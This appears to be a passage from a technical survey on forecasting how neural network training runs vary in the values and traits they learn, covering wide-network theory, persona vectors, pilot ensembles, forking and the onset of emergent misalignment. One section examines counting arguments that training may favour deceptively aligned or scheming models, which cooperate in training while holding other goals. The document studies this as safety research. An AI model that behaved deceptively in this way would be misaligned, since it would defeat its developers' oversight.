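For networks with very wide layers, theorists can calculate how outputs will vary across initializations before any training takes place. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that as the layers get wider, each weight needs to move less and less during training. In the limit, the network's output changes in a straight line with its weights:

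output after training = initial output + gradient at initialization × change in weights

With squared error, this equation has an exact solution. For a single training example and a new input *x*, fully trained networks give

final output on *x* = *k* × label + (initial output on *x* − *k* × initial output on the example)

where *k* measures how strongly an update on the training example also changes the output on *x*. The first term is the same in every run. The part in brackets is what remains of the random starting point after training, and it differs between runs.

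The table shows a hypothetical case in which the label is 1 and the initial outputs on the two inputs have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of *k*.

| *k* | Average final output | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with a positive output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the training example itself) | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.22 | more than 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 88% |
| 0 (unrelated input) | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |

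All runs agree on the training example. The less the new input has in common with that example, the more the answer depends on the initial weights. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in stress tests, and here it follows from the equations.

Lee and colleagues checked their full calculation against 100 trained networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units. The average and spread of the networks' outputs followed the predictions throughout training. But the training set had only 128 examples, and the approximation gets worse as the dataset grows unless the network grows too.

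Lee and colleagues show that when all the layers are trained, the distribution they predict for gradient descent is generally not the Bayesian posterior of any probabilistic model. The spread in their experiment also differed noticeably from the Bayesian one. Both their theory and Mingard and colleagues' account allow the odds to be calculated without following each run, but the resulting odds differ.

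Mingard and colleagues compared the wide-network theory with real training runs on the digit task. Even ten million samples from the theory did not include functions that accounted for about 34 percent of the real runs. The researchers suspect that the theory's assumption of an extremely small learning rate may be responsible.

Language models depart further from the theory. In the wide limit, the hidden layers barely change, so the network doesn't develop new internal features. But Baherwani and colleagues found that language models acquire some abilities when attention heads suddenly start attending to the right tokens. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some layers of modern networks may operate far from the conditions they studied. The theory shows that the spread between runs can be calculated in principle, but nobody can yet use the theory to calculate how often an assistant will favour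 honesty over approval.

### Known odds still leave runs uncertain

Suppose a developer knows the exact distribution for a configuration, and two generalizations have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Two independent runs will agree if both land on the first or both land on the second:

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

If 70 percent of training runs learn one generalization and 30 percent learn another, two independent runs will agree 58 percent of the time. The best forecast for any single run is the more common generalization, which will be wrong 30 percent of the time. A developer who knows this distribution exactly can't improve the forecast by studying the distribution further.

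| Probabilities of the two generalizations | Chance that two runs agree | Error rate of the best forecast for one run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 58% | 30% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 82% | 10% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 98% | 1% |

Complete agreement is even less likely across a value profile, because a profile covers many choices. If each of ten questions had two possible answers, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and all answers were independent, two runs would agree on about six questions on average and on all ten only 0.4 percent of the time.

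Low path dependence can therefore mean two things. Hubinger defines it as similar runs converging on the same solution. Mingard and colleagues' results support a weaker claim, that the path of training has little effect on the probability of each solution. In their experiments, a few tens of different functions accounted for 90 percent of the runs. The weaker claim implies that runs will learn the same values only if one generalization has nearly all the probability.

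The same reasoning limits the evidence for high path dependence. Variation between seeds, such as the differences Hubinger cites between McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs, doesn't show that the path of training changed the probabilities of different outcomes, because independent draws from a fixed distribution would differ too. In Ootani's experiments, for example, rounding changed which seeds grokked but had no detectable effect on how many did.

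The calculation also affects Hubinger's conclusion. If deceptive alignment had a probability of 0.7 under low path dependence, three runs in ten would avoid it. Retraining would then produce acceptable models quite often, but a developer would need some way to distinguish them from deceptive models, which by assumption behave the same in training.

### Do counting arguments show which functions training favours?

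Hubinger's case under low path dependence includes a counting argument. There is essentially one way to have exactly the intended goal, but a model with almost any long-term goal can cooperate during training. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument about scheming, a term for the same kind of strategic deception. If more of the possible high-performing models are schemers, training should be more likely to select one, other things being equal.

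Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible problems, which have 19,999 possible sums. The network learns to add, even though only a tiny share of the functions that answer all 992 training problems correctly would get even half of the other problems right. That share is too small for standard high-precision software to compute.

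Normal training avoids solutions that fit the training data but fail on new inputs, even though such solutions are numerous and close by. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained classifiers to fail this way. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data and close to chance on the test, and their weights were often near those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5 percent.

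Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't treat every possibility as equally likely just because we have no reason to favour one. They reject simplicity arguments for scheming on similar grounds. A network that gives the same answer to everything outside its training set would also be simple, but training doesn't usually produce one.

In the replies, defenders of counting arguments say that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Many more weight settings compute a simple function than a complicated one, so counting weight settings predicts that networks will generalize. Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are then equivalent, because a simpler specification leaves more details free to vary. A sceptical reader asks what counting adds once simplicity determines the weights.

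Mingard and colleagues' P(*f*) is a weighted count of this kind. It measures the share of random weight settings that compute a function. An equal count would give each of the 10³⁰ functions the same chance, but a few tens of them turned out to account for 90 percent of the probability. This supports both Belrose and Pope's objection to counting functions equally and the reply that a properly weighted count can be informative.

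Whether training favours deceptive models depends on how much of the weight space produces deceptive behaviour, compared with honest behaviour, in a model capable of deception, and on how closely training follows those proportions. Nobody has measured either for a large language model, so the two points above don't settle the question.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) restates the problem with a puzzle about an equilateral triangle inscribed in a circle. The chance that a random chord is longer than the triangle's side is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether we choose the chord by picking random endpoints, a random point along a radius, or a random midpoint. Similarly, the share of possible goals that are harmful depends on how we describe the space of goals.

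One commenter replies that harmless goals would make up a tiny fraction of almost any such space. The post's author answers that few of the possible DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection produces legs readily.

The developer of a neural network chooses the distribution of initial weights, the data and the update rule, so each way the network might generalize has a definite probability, even if nobody can calculate it. Repeating the training many times is a better guide to that probability than counting the goals that fit the training data. Langosco and colleagues' agents, for example, mostly learned to seek the coin when it was moved in a few training levels, although countless other goals would have fitted those levels.

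### Experiments that would separate the accounts

To test whether the training path affects how likely a model is to learn each generalization, researchers need to compare the distribution of outcomes across many runs. They could train two groups of models on the same examples, with a different order for each group and many seeds in each. Each generalization should appear equally often in both groups if only the data and objective matter, and at different rates if the path matters too.

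Such experiments need far more runs than most studies have used. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from 70 to 50 percent at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 90 runs per group. Detecting a change from 70 to 60 percent would take about 350 per group. Comparing one run from each group would be almost useless, since two runs would disagree 42 percent of the time even if the order made no difference.

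The posterior account also needs testing on harder cases, where two rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers on new inputs, as in the grammar experiments. Mingard and colleagues compared functions on ordinary test images, where the networks got nearly every answer right. For a small enough network, researchers could estimate the posterior probability of each rule and compare it with the share of trained runs that follow it. A large gap would show that training adds a bias beyond the one already present in the random weights.

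Extending some runs well past the usual stopping point would help distinguish lasting differences from temporary ones. If the clusters of runs merge, as they would when a late feature replaces the earlier ones, the runs differed only in how far along they were. If the clusters persist, the differences are at least stable over that length of training. Researchers can also copy a partly trained model and continue training the copies with different seeds to find out when the outcome becomes fixed.

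Post-training is another problem for the posterior account, which assumes a fixed training set and random initial weights. Each stage of post-training starts from the previous stage's weights, and Liu and colleagues found that an extra DPO stage could change the effect of later GRPO training. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates its own training answers, so the dataset depends on the model's earlier training. Testing the posterior account on assistants would therefore require repeating the whole sequence of stages, because a match within each stage would not show that their order is irrelevant.

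## What can be predicted before a run starts?

Before starting a full training run, a developer can examine the training data, the base model and the results of smaller runs. This evidence is most useful for predicting the average outcome of a configuration. It is less useful for predicting the spread between runs, and hardly useful for predicting the result of a particular seed, because most of it is the same for every seed.

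### Measuring training data against a trait direction

One way to forecast the average outcome is to check whether the training data push the model towards a trait. Researchers look for the trait in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a direction for unsafe advice in four steps:

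1. They took safe and unsafe answers to the same medical questions.
2. They ran a model on each answer and recorded its activations at a given layer.
3. They averaged the activations for the unsafe answers and for the safe ones.
4. They subtracted the safe average from the unsafe average.

The result is a vector (a list of numbers), *v*. Adding a multiple of *v* to a model's activations while it generates text can make its advice unsafe. The effect was strongest at the middle layers.

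To turn such a direction into a forecast, a researcher can compare the activations for the training answers with those for other answers to the same prompts, and measure how far the difference points along *v*:

projection = (average for training answers − average for comparison answers) · *v* / length of *v*

Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers and *v* is (2, 0). A dataset that shifts the average by (1.5, 3) has a projection of 1.5. Another that shifts it by (0.1, 5) has a projection of 0.1, although it changes the activations more overall. The first dataset is therefore predicted to strengthen the trait more.

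Chen and colleagues studied such directions in *Persona Vectors* (2025). *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes strong correlations between how training data project onto persona vectors and how behaviour changes after training. For preference training, it uses a related method that compares the model's activations for the accepted and rejected answers before that training begins.

If the correlation is strong, a developer can rank datasets by risk. To predict how often a model will misbehave, the developer also needs to calibrate the projections against the rates of bad answers in completed runs.

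A direction found before training is useful for prediction only if it still affects the model's behavior afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions from pretraining checkpoints and used them to steer later versions of the same model. Directions from early in pretraining still steered the post-trained model.

But whether data moves a model along a direction can depend on the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an experiment that trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest, activated the misaligned persona. Full fine-tuning on the same data, from the same starting weights, did not. A forecast based only on the data would predict the same result for both methods, so it would be wrong about one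 of them.

Researchers also have few cases on which to test such forecasts. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) presents datasets meant to supply the additional examples needed to test theories of side effects. Researchers could use them to compare methods such as asking a language model to predict the side effects, screening the data with activations, and training a specialised forecasting model.

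### From one topic to another

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the rate of a behaviour on one topic predicts its rate on another. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers that gave unsafe advice or flattered the user, then measured how often the models did the same on topics absent from training. They found that

Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on training topic)

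where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The intercept α and slope β depend on the pair of topics.

Suppose earlier runs give α = −0.5 and β = 0.6. A model that answers 90 percent of medical questions unsafely should then answer about 61 percent of questions on the new topic unsafely. If the medical rate could be anywhere from 80 to 95 percent, the forecast for the new topic ranges from 50 to 69 percent.

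For 14 pairs of topics, a single line explained at least 90 percent of the variance across all five models. Mukherjee and colleagues then fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median share of variance explained was 94 percent for flattery but 67 percent for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

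The developer still has to train the model to measure its rate on the training topic. The line saves the developer from testing on new topics, but it can predict those results before training only if the developer can estimate the training-topic rate some other way, perhaps from a smaller run.

The high percentages may also overstate how well the method would separate similar runs. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the learning rate from 0.00000001 to 0.01, so some runs learned almost nothing and others learned the behaviour thoroughly. Differences between such runs are easier to predict than differences between runs that show the behaviour at nearly equal rates on the training topic. They list only one seed for fine-tuning the original weights, so the results don't show whether runs with different seeds fall on the same line.

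Changing the LoRA rank (the size of the added weights) or the weight decay barely changed the slope for unsafe advice. For all ten pairs of topics, the slope was shallower when only the last three layers were trained than when only the first three were. The choice of layers had almost no effect on flattery, which was about as strong on new topics as on the training topic.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the slopes for Qwen2.5-14B under LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13. They trained on bad advice and measured behaviour. The insecure-code result, where the two methods affected the persona differently, seems to conflict with this, but it concerns code and internal activations. A forecast checked on one kind of data may not hold for the other.

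### Overlap with weights that matter for safety

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe when the data contain nothing harmful. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, tried to explain which datasets do this. They used the Fisher information matrix, *F*, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. For a small weight change Δ, the loss of alignment is approximately

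½ × Δᵀ *F* Δ

If *F* is 100 for one weight and 1 for another, with no interaction between them, moving the first by 0.1 has an effect of 0.5, while the same change to the second has an effect of only 0.005. Springer and colleagues estimated *F* from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity.

They argue that training can drift into these directions even if it starts out avoiding them, because the updates change direction along the way. Under their assumptions, the drift grows at least with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of the drift, so it grows at least with the fourth power of time. Doubling a short run would then multiply this damage by about 16. Their experiments tested whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions and whether overlap with those directions predicts harm, but didn't test the fourth-power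 rate.

Springer and colleagues used a compressed version of the formula to compute an overlap score from each fine-tuned model's weight change. They used seven datasets and two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. Another language model graded the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones. It missed a set of 100 ordinary instructions that an earlier method had selected as likely to damage safety. Training on this set raised the two models' harmfulness from 1.24 and 1.11 to about 3.7. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness.

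Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment. Its formula uses the weight change, which is known only after fine-tuning, although they say the score needs only the dataset and a precomputed *F*. A developer could estimate the weight change from a short trial, but the theory implies that its direction may shift later in the run.

Any forecast should also account for the base model. In the same study, full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems left the Qwen model with a harmfulness score of 3.42 and the Llama model with 1.38.

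### Which questions will go wrong?

A model misaligned by fine-tuning may answer one question harmfully and another safely. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested whether the model's activations before fine-tuning predict which questions it will answer harmfully. The researchers ran the test questions through the model before fine-tuning and measured how strongly each question's activations pointed along 150 random directions. They then fitted a regression to predict the fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores from these measurements, and checked it on held-out questions.

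A regression on the activations explained between 22 and 52 percent of the variance across questions. On 1,414 ordinary user questions, its typical error was about 20 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 26.5 points from predicting the average score for every question. Shuffling the scores removed the predictive power, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance.

This method forecasts which questions will go wrong, but it can't forecast which runs will, because every seed starts from the same model and so has the same activations before fine-tuning. The regression also needs scores from a finished model. A developer could fit it to one run and apply it to the next, but that works only if the same questions go wrong in both, which the experiment did not test.

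The same researchers looked for learning-rate schedules that would make a model learn equally well from bad financial advice but stay better aligned. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with several schedules, then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower training error and better alignment than the other. The largest alignment advantage in such a pair was 10 to 19 points when they tested on 24 questions but only 1.5 to 4 points with 200 or more, so most of the apparent advantages on the small test were noise.

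In these runs, lower training error usually went with worse alignment. The correlation between training error and alignment score reached 0.84 on a set of 320 questions about harm. This suggests that a developer could forecast the average alignment score by predicting the training error and then using earlier runs to convert it into an alignment score.

Developers already have tools for predicting error. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains that scaling laws relate a model's error to its size, data and computation, but don't determine its other properties. Developers would therefore need to check the conversion from error to alignment for each new kind of data.

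### Estimating the spread from small runs

A developer can forecast the spread by training a pilot ensemble, which consists of many runs at each of several small sizes. Runs of the same size differ only in seed. The developer then removes measurement noise, fits a distribution to the results at each size, and extrapolates the trend in these distributions to the full size.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. A pilot with a tenth of each uses about a hundredth of the full run's compute, so 30 pilots use about 30 percent. With a hundredth of each, 30 pilots use only about 0.3 percent, but predicting the full run from them requires extrapolating much further.

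The method works only if the small models can show the trait and the pilots include the same sources of randomness as the full run. The settings must also scale consistently, and the distribution must change smoothly with model size.

Even a smooth change can be misleading. Suppose the odds that a run acquires a trait rise about twelvefold with every tenfold increase in size. The table shows the results.

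| Parameters | Runs that acquire the trait | Standard deviation between runs | Chance that 20 runs all lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.7% | 0.08 | 87% |
| 1 billion | 7.6% | 0.26 | 21% |
| 10 billion | 50% | 0.50 | less than 0.001% |
| 100 billion | 92% | 0.26 | less than 0.001% |

Half of all runs at 10 billion parameters acquire the trait, but a developer who trained 20 pilots at each of the two smaller sizes would have an 18 percent chance of never seeing it. With enough pilots to measure the standard deviation accurately, the developer would see it rise from 0.08 to 0.26 between those two sizes. Another increase by the same factor would give 0.86, which is impossible because an outcome coded as 0 or 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. Extrapolating the odds of acquiring the trait and calculating the standard deviation from them is safer.

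A sharp threshold between the pilot size and the full size is worse, because the pilots may show no trend to extrapolate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe how this could happen as the amount of data grows. They compare a simple solution that fits the data slightly less well with a complex one that fits better. Under Bayesian inference, which the last section compared with ordinary training, and with smaller terms left out,

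log odds of the simple solution = (difference in complexity) × log *n* − *n* × (difference in error)

where *n* is the number of training examples. The first term favours the simple solution, but the second grows faster and eventually outweighs it.

Suppose the simple solution is lower in complexity by 10 but higher in error by 0.001. With 100,000 examples, the odds favour the simple solution by more than three million to one. With 150,000, they favour the complex solution by more than a trillion to one. Pilot runs on 100,000 examples would therefore all reach the simple solution, while the larger run would reach the complex one. If only the simple solution is aligned, the pilots would give false reassurance about the larger run. If only the complex solution is aligned, they would make the larger run look worse than it is.

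Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that ordinary training may not follow this rule, so a real switch could be less abrupt or come at a different point. The arithmetic experiments also had such a boundary, since no run with fewer than three layers succeeded.

A developer can avoid extrapolating across model sizes by repeating only post-training on the full-size base model, which usually takes much less compute than repeating pretraining. The resulting estimate still leaves out any variation from pretraining.

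### How a change in the data alters the spread

A developer who has an ensemble for one dataset may be able to estimate the spread for a slightly different dataset without training a new ensemble. Training data attribution is the study of how a model would differ if some examples had been left out. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat a trained model as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the dataset. They ask how the whole distribution, rather than one model, would change.

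One way to define a training example's influence is as the difference between the distributions of outcomes with and without it in the training data. This difference can be measured by the change in the average, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

To avoid retraining, they start with several models trained on the full dataset and estimate how each model's weights would shift:

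weights without the example ≈ original weights + (1/*N*) × *H*⁻¹ × gradient for that example

Here *N* is the number of training examples and *H* describes the curvature of the training error. Applying the shift to every model gives an approximate sample of retrained models.

The five hypothetical runs had misaligned answer rates of 8, 11, 9, 20 and 12 percent. Suppose the method estimates that removing a group of examples would lower the fourth rate to 11 percent and leave the others unchanged. The average would fall only from 12 to 10.2 percent, but the standard deviation would fall from 4.7 to 1.6 percentage points. A method that estimated only averages would miss this reduction in variation between runs, which is most of the benefit.

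Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar contrast in a small curve-fitting task. Removing one data point changed the average prediction most, while removing another hardly changed the average but made the runs disagree much more. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, they identified examples whose removal should reduce the variance, and retraining without them confirmed that it did. In a third experiment, which used data on concrete strength, the distributions they predicted were closer to the retrained models' distributions than the original distribution was.

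These tasks are far simpler than training an assistant. The method also needs an initial ensemble, so it can't supply the first estimate of spread. It estimates the effect of removing data as a small adjustment to each finished model, so it will probably miss cases where the removal would send some runs to a different cluster. The theory behind the formula assumes that training has settled near a minimum, which may not hold for language models that see their data only once or a few times.

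*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends distributional methods to large language models. Checking such a forecast of spread still requires many retrained models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that removing a single example changes the distribution so little that researchers need many runs to detect the effect. A poor match with one retrained model therefore doesn't show that the method has failed.

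### Scoring a forecast for one seed

A forecast for a particular run is a probability, such as a 30 percent chance that the run acquires a trait. The Brier score measures its error as

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the run acquires the trait and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a fraction *p* of runs acquire the trait and the forecaster always gives the probability *q*, the expected score is

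*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p*. If 30 percent of runs acquire the trait and nothing distinguishes the seeds, the best expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

| Forecast for every seed | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.70 |

Always predicting "no" is right 70 percent of the time but scores worse than forecasting a 30 percent chance of "yes" for every seed, because it treats an uncertain outcome as certain. To score below the constant forecast's 0.21, a forecaster must generally give higher probabilities to the seeds that turn out "yes".

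Projections of the training data, activations of the base model and pilot ensembles can't be used alone to predict the outcome of a single seed, because the forecast would be the same for every seed. A method that could do this would need an input that varies with the seed, such as the starting values of the added weights or the order of the examples. In Dodge and colleagues' experiments with BERT, each of these explained at most 27 percent of the variance. If either explained that much here, the Brier score would fall only from 0.21 to about 0.15. The forecaster would also need to train many runs from each set of starting weights to learn which sets tend to do well.

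In Ootani's grokking experiments, a full training run with one processor thread helped predict whether the same seed would grok with four. With four threads, 81 of 300 seeds grokked, so forecasting that base rate for every seed would score 0.197. Forecasting from each seed's one-thread result lowers the score to 0.132, a reduction of a third. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the same runs are used to set the probabilities and to score them. Each one-thread run also took as much training as the run it was meant to predict.

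Testing a prediction method that uses less compute would require many runs. Suppose a method divides seeds into two equal groups, one in which 50 percent of runs acquire the trait and one in which 10 percent do. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.17, compared with 0.21 for predicting the 30 percent base rate for every seed. Researchers would need about 130 completed runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting this improvement at the usual significance level.

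Testing a forecast of how runs will vary requires many runs of the same configuration, which is feasible for small models but not for frontier training. If a developer forecasts a 30 percent chance of a trait and trains one model, the forecast's squared error will be 0.49 if the trait appears and 0.09 if it does not, and neither result shows whether 30 percent was right. Checking that a 90 percent interval contains about 90 percent of runs also takes many runs. Developers could still record forecasts for successive models and score them together, although the configuration would change each time.

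None of these experiments forecast a value trait for a frontier model. Springer and colleagues' larger model had 3 billion parameters, Mukherjee and colleagues' largest had 14 billion, and the study of activations and test questions used models with 32 billion. All three studies fine-tuned released models on fairly small datasets, so they don't show how well similar forecasts would work for a full pipeline of pretraining and several stages of post-training.

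## Can the outcome be read or changed while a run is under way?

Once a run has started, a developer can test the partly trained model, which was not available for any earlier forecast. How much this helps depends on when the outcome becomes fixed. If a trait settles early, an early test can show how the run will end, and the developer can restart a bad run without wasting much compute. An early test reveals little about a trait that settles late, but the developer still has time to intervene.

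### Forking a run

Researchers can find out when an outcome becomes fixed by forking. They train a model to step *k*, copy it several times, continue each copy with different random choices, and compare the finished models. Repeating this from several separate runs splits the variance in two:

between-run variance = variance between the groups' averages + average variance within a group

Here a group is a set of copies of the same partly trained model. The variance within groups comes from random choices made after step *k*, so no measurement of the model at that step can predict it.

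Suppose that 30 percent of runs acquire a trait. The table uses hypothetical figures to show how researchers could use forking to find the best expected score for any forecast made at a given point in a run. The scores are Brier scores, as in the last section.

| Fork point | Copies that acquire the trait | Lowest expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 30% in every group | 0.21 |
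| 10% of the way | 50% in half the groups, 10% in the rest | 0.17 |
| 50% of the way | 96% in a quarter of the groups, 8% in the rest | 0.06 |

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, forked image classifiers in this way, giving the copies different data orders and different random changes to the photographs. They compared two finished copies with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ by testing networks on the straight line between them:

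weights at α = α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂, for α from 0 to 1

The barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error of the two copies. Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. Frankle and colleagues allowed a barrier of up to 2 percentage points. Kwok and colleagues later used the same kind of barrier to study single small changes to the weights.

When Frankle and colleagues forked a run into two copies at the start of training, only the copies of their smallest network, a digit classifier, ended up connected, meaning that error stayed low along the straight line between their weights. For the other networks, error in the middle of that line rose to the level of random guessing. Copies of two CIFAR-10 networks were connected if the fork came after 1.5 or 3 percent of training, and copies of two ImageNet networks were connected if it came after 16 or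 20 percent.

Copies forked later also have less time to separate, which alone could have produced this pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 copies for the full number of steps after each fork, and the results were almost identical. It mattered more whether they measured the barrier on test data or training data. When they used training data, Inception-v3, one of the ImageNet networks, was unstable at every fork point they tried.

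### Do connected runs share a strategy?

Connected models can still disagree on individual inputs, so a developer needs to know whether connectivity is related to behaviour. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, using the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. They measured the largest barrier on any section of the line between each pair of models, then sorted the models into two groups, with small barriers between models in the same group.

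The 12 models in the smaller group averaged 83.9 percent accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs, close to the larger group's 84.4. On pairs where both sentences contain the same words but the first does not imply the second, the smaller group averaged 9.6 percent and the larger group 30.1. The models in the smaller group seem to have made little use of word order.

The larger group used a different shortcut, treating a sentence as if it implied any phrase or clause inside it. For example, "If the doctor slept, the lawyer left" does not imply that the doctor slept, and models in the smaller group tended to do better on such sentences. The groups therefore differed in strategy, and neither was simply better at the task.

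Group membership only partly predicts a model's behaviour. The standard deviation within the larger group was 11 points, and the published averages imply that membership explains about 29 percent of the variance in accuracy on the shared-word pairs. A continuous measure of how close each model was to the two groups was a better predictor, with an absolute correlation above 0.65.

Results on other tasks were less clear. Juneja and colleagues also found two groups among 100 models they had trained to recognise duplicate questions. However, the groups' scores on reordered questions differed by only about one point, and ordinary performance was more closely related to the barriers. In a grammar task, one of 48 models stood apart from the rest, and it did best on unfamiliar sentences. RoBERTa models, which are versions of BERT with longer pretraining, formed no clear groups.

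Juneja and colleagues compared the duplicate-question models at three stages of fine-tuning to see whether any changed groups. Some models near the edge of the group that relied on the shortcut drifted towards the other group, while models near the centre of either group moved further in. Juneja and colleagues suggest that early connectivity may predict a model's final strategy, but they did not test this by scoring forecasts. The method also needs other runs for comparison, so a developer who trains only one model can't use it.

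When Juneja and colleagues trained only the new final layer first and then the whole network, the barriers shrank and the models no longer formed distinct groups. The models became more alike, though their scores on the shared-word pairs shifted only slightly.

### Early forks and slow routes

*Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the hidden Markov method that van der Wal and colleagues later used to identify the two PolyPythias outliers. The paper applied the method to 40 runs of each of several tasks and mapped the states each run passed through during training.

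In one task, a small transformer had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. All the runs started in the same state. Some went directly to the state where they solved the task, while others passed through one or two other states first. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and runs that spend longer in it take longer to converge. The routes separated soon after the models had memorised the training examples. At that point, the overall size of the weights fell by 1.7 standard deviations on the direct route and by 0.6 or 2.1 on the slower ones.

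The share of checkpoints that a run spent in each state explained 98 percent of the variance in how long it took to learn the addition task. The calculation uses the whole run, and a run that spends longer in an early state will finish later, so the result is not a forecast. Hu and colleagues also distinguish it from a forecast. They measured when each run learned the task, but not which of several solutions it learned.

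Small design changes also altered the variation between runs, which is the more useful result for a developer. When the researchers added layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network on a steady scale, and used smaller batches, the addition runs converged about 30 times faster and all took the same route. When they instead removed two stabilising features from an image classifier, 12 of its 40 runs entered a detour state. Those 12 took about 7,300 steps on average to converge, compared with about 3,500 for the 29 runs that moved from the starting state onto the fast route. At least one run was in both groups.

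Because these differences appeared early, Hu and colleagues suggest comparing settings by training a few seeds briefly on each and checking how much the results vary. This check for instability would take little compute, but it can't detect a trait that appears only near the end of training.

### When misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout their fine-tuning runs on insecure code. At each one, they compared the model with its counterpart trained on secure code, and recorded the last checkpoint at which the difference in alignment was not statistically significant. They also measured the model's insecure-coding skill at that point, as a percentage of its final skill.

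| Run, from earliest onset to latest | Coding skill learned by the last safe step | Last safe step (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 100.0% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 93.3% | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 75.1% | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 96.6% | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 87.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 100.0% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 98.5% | 36 |

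On average, the models had learned 93 percent of the skill before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, a developer could have stopped early, kept at least 90 percent of the skill and avoided measurable misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment of this kind results from training for too long.

The right time to stop can depend on the seed, so developers have to test checkpoints in every run. Step 24 was safe in the first Qwen3-235B run, but in the second run the model became misaligned well before that step.

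Some of the gap between the two Qwen runs may be noise. A checkpoint counts as safe if the test fails to find a difference, and the procedure picks the latest safe checkpoint. Suppose a model is already misaligned at the last four checkpoints before the end, and each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The chance that at least one of the four will look safe is then 59 percent, and a false pass would make the recorded onset too late. Early onsets are more reliable because every later checkpoint must have shown a significant difference, so the onset after step 12 is better established than the one after step 24.

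The seeds differ more on truthfulness. With seed 100, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned the whole coding skill by its last safe step, step 20. With seed 200, its last safe step was step 3, when it had learned only 6 percent of the skill. Llama-3.1-70B did better with seed 200, learning 93 percent by its last safe step, step 32. With seed 100, its last safe step was step 12, when it had learned nothing. Early stopping would have worked in only one of the two runs for each model.

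It also failed when Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice, which is closer to the harm. Misalignment appeared, on average, after 39 percent of the fall in training error, and no model could keep 90 percent of the progress and stay aligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* similarly found that misalignment from risky financial advice mostly rises as training error falls. With insecure code, however, alignment scores were almost uncorrelated with progress on the coding task, so training progress is a useful warning only for some datasets.

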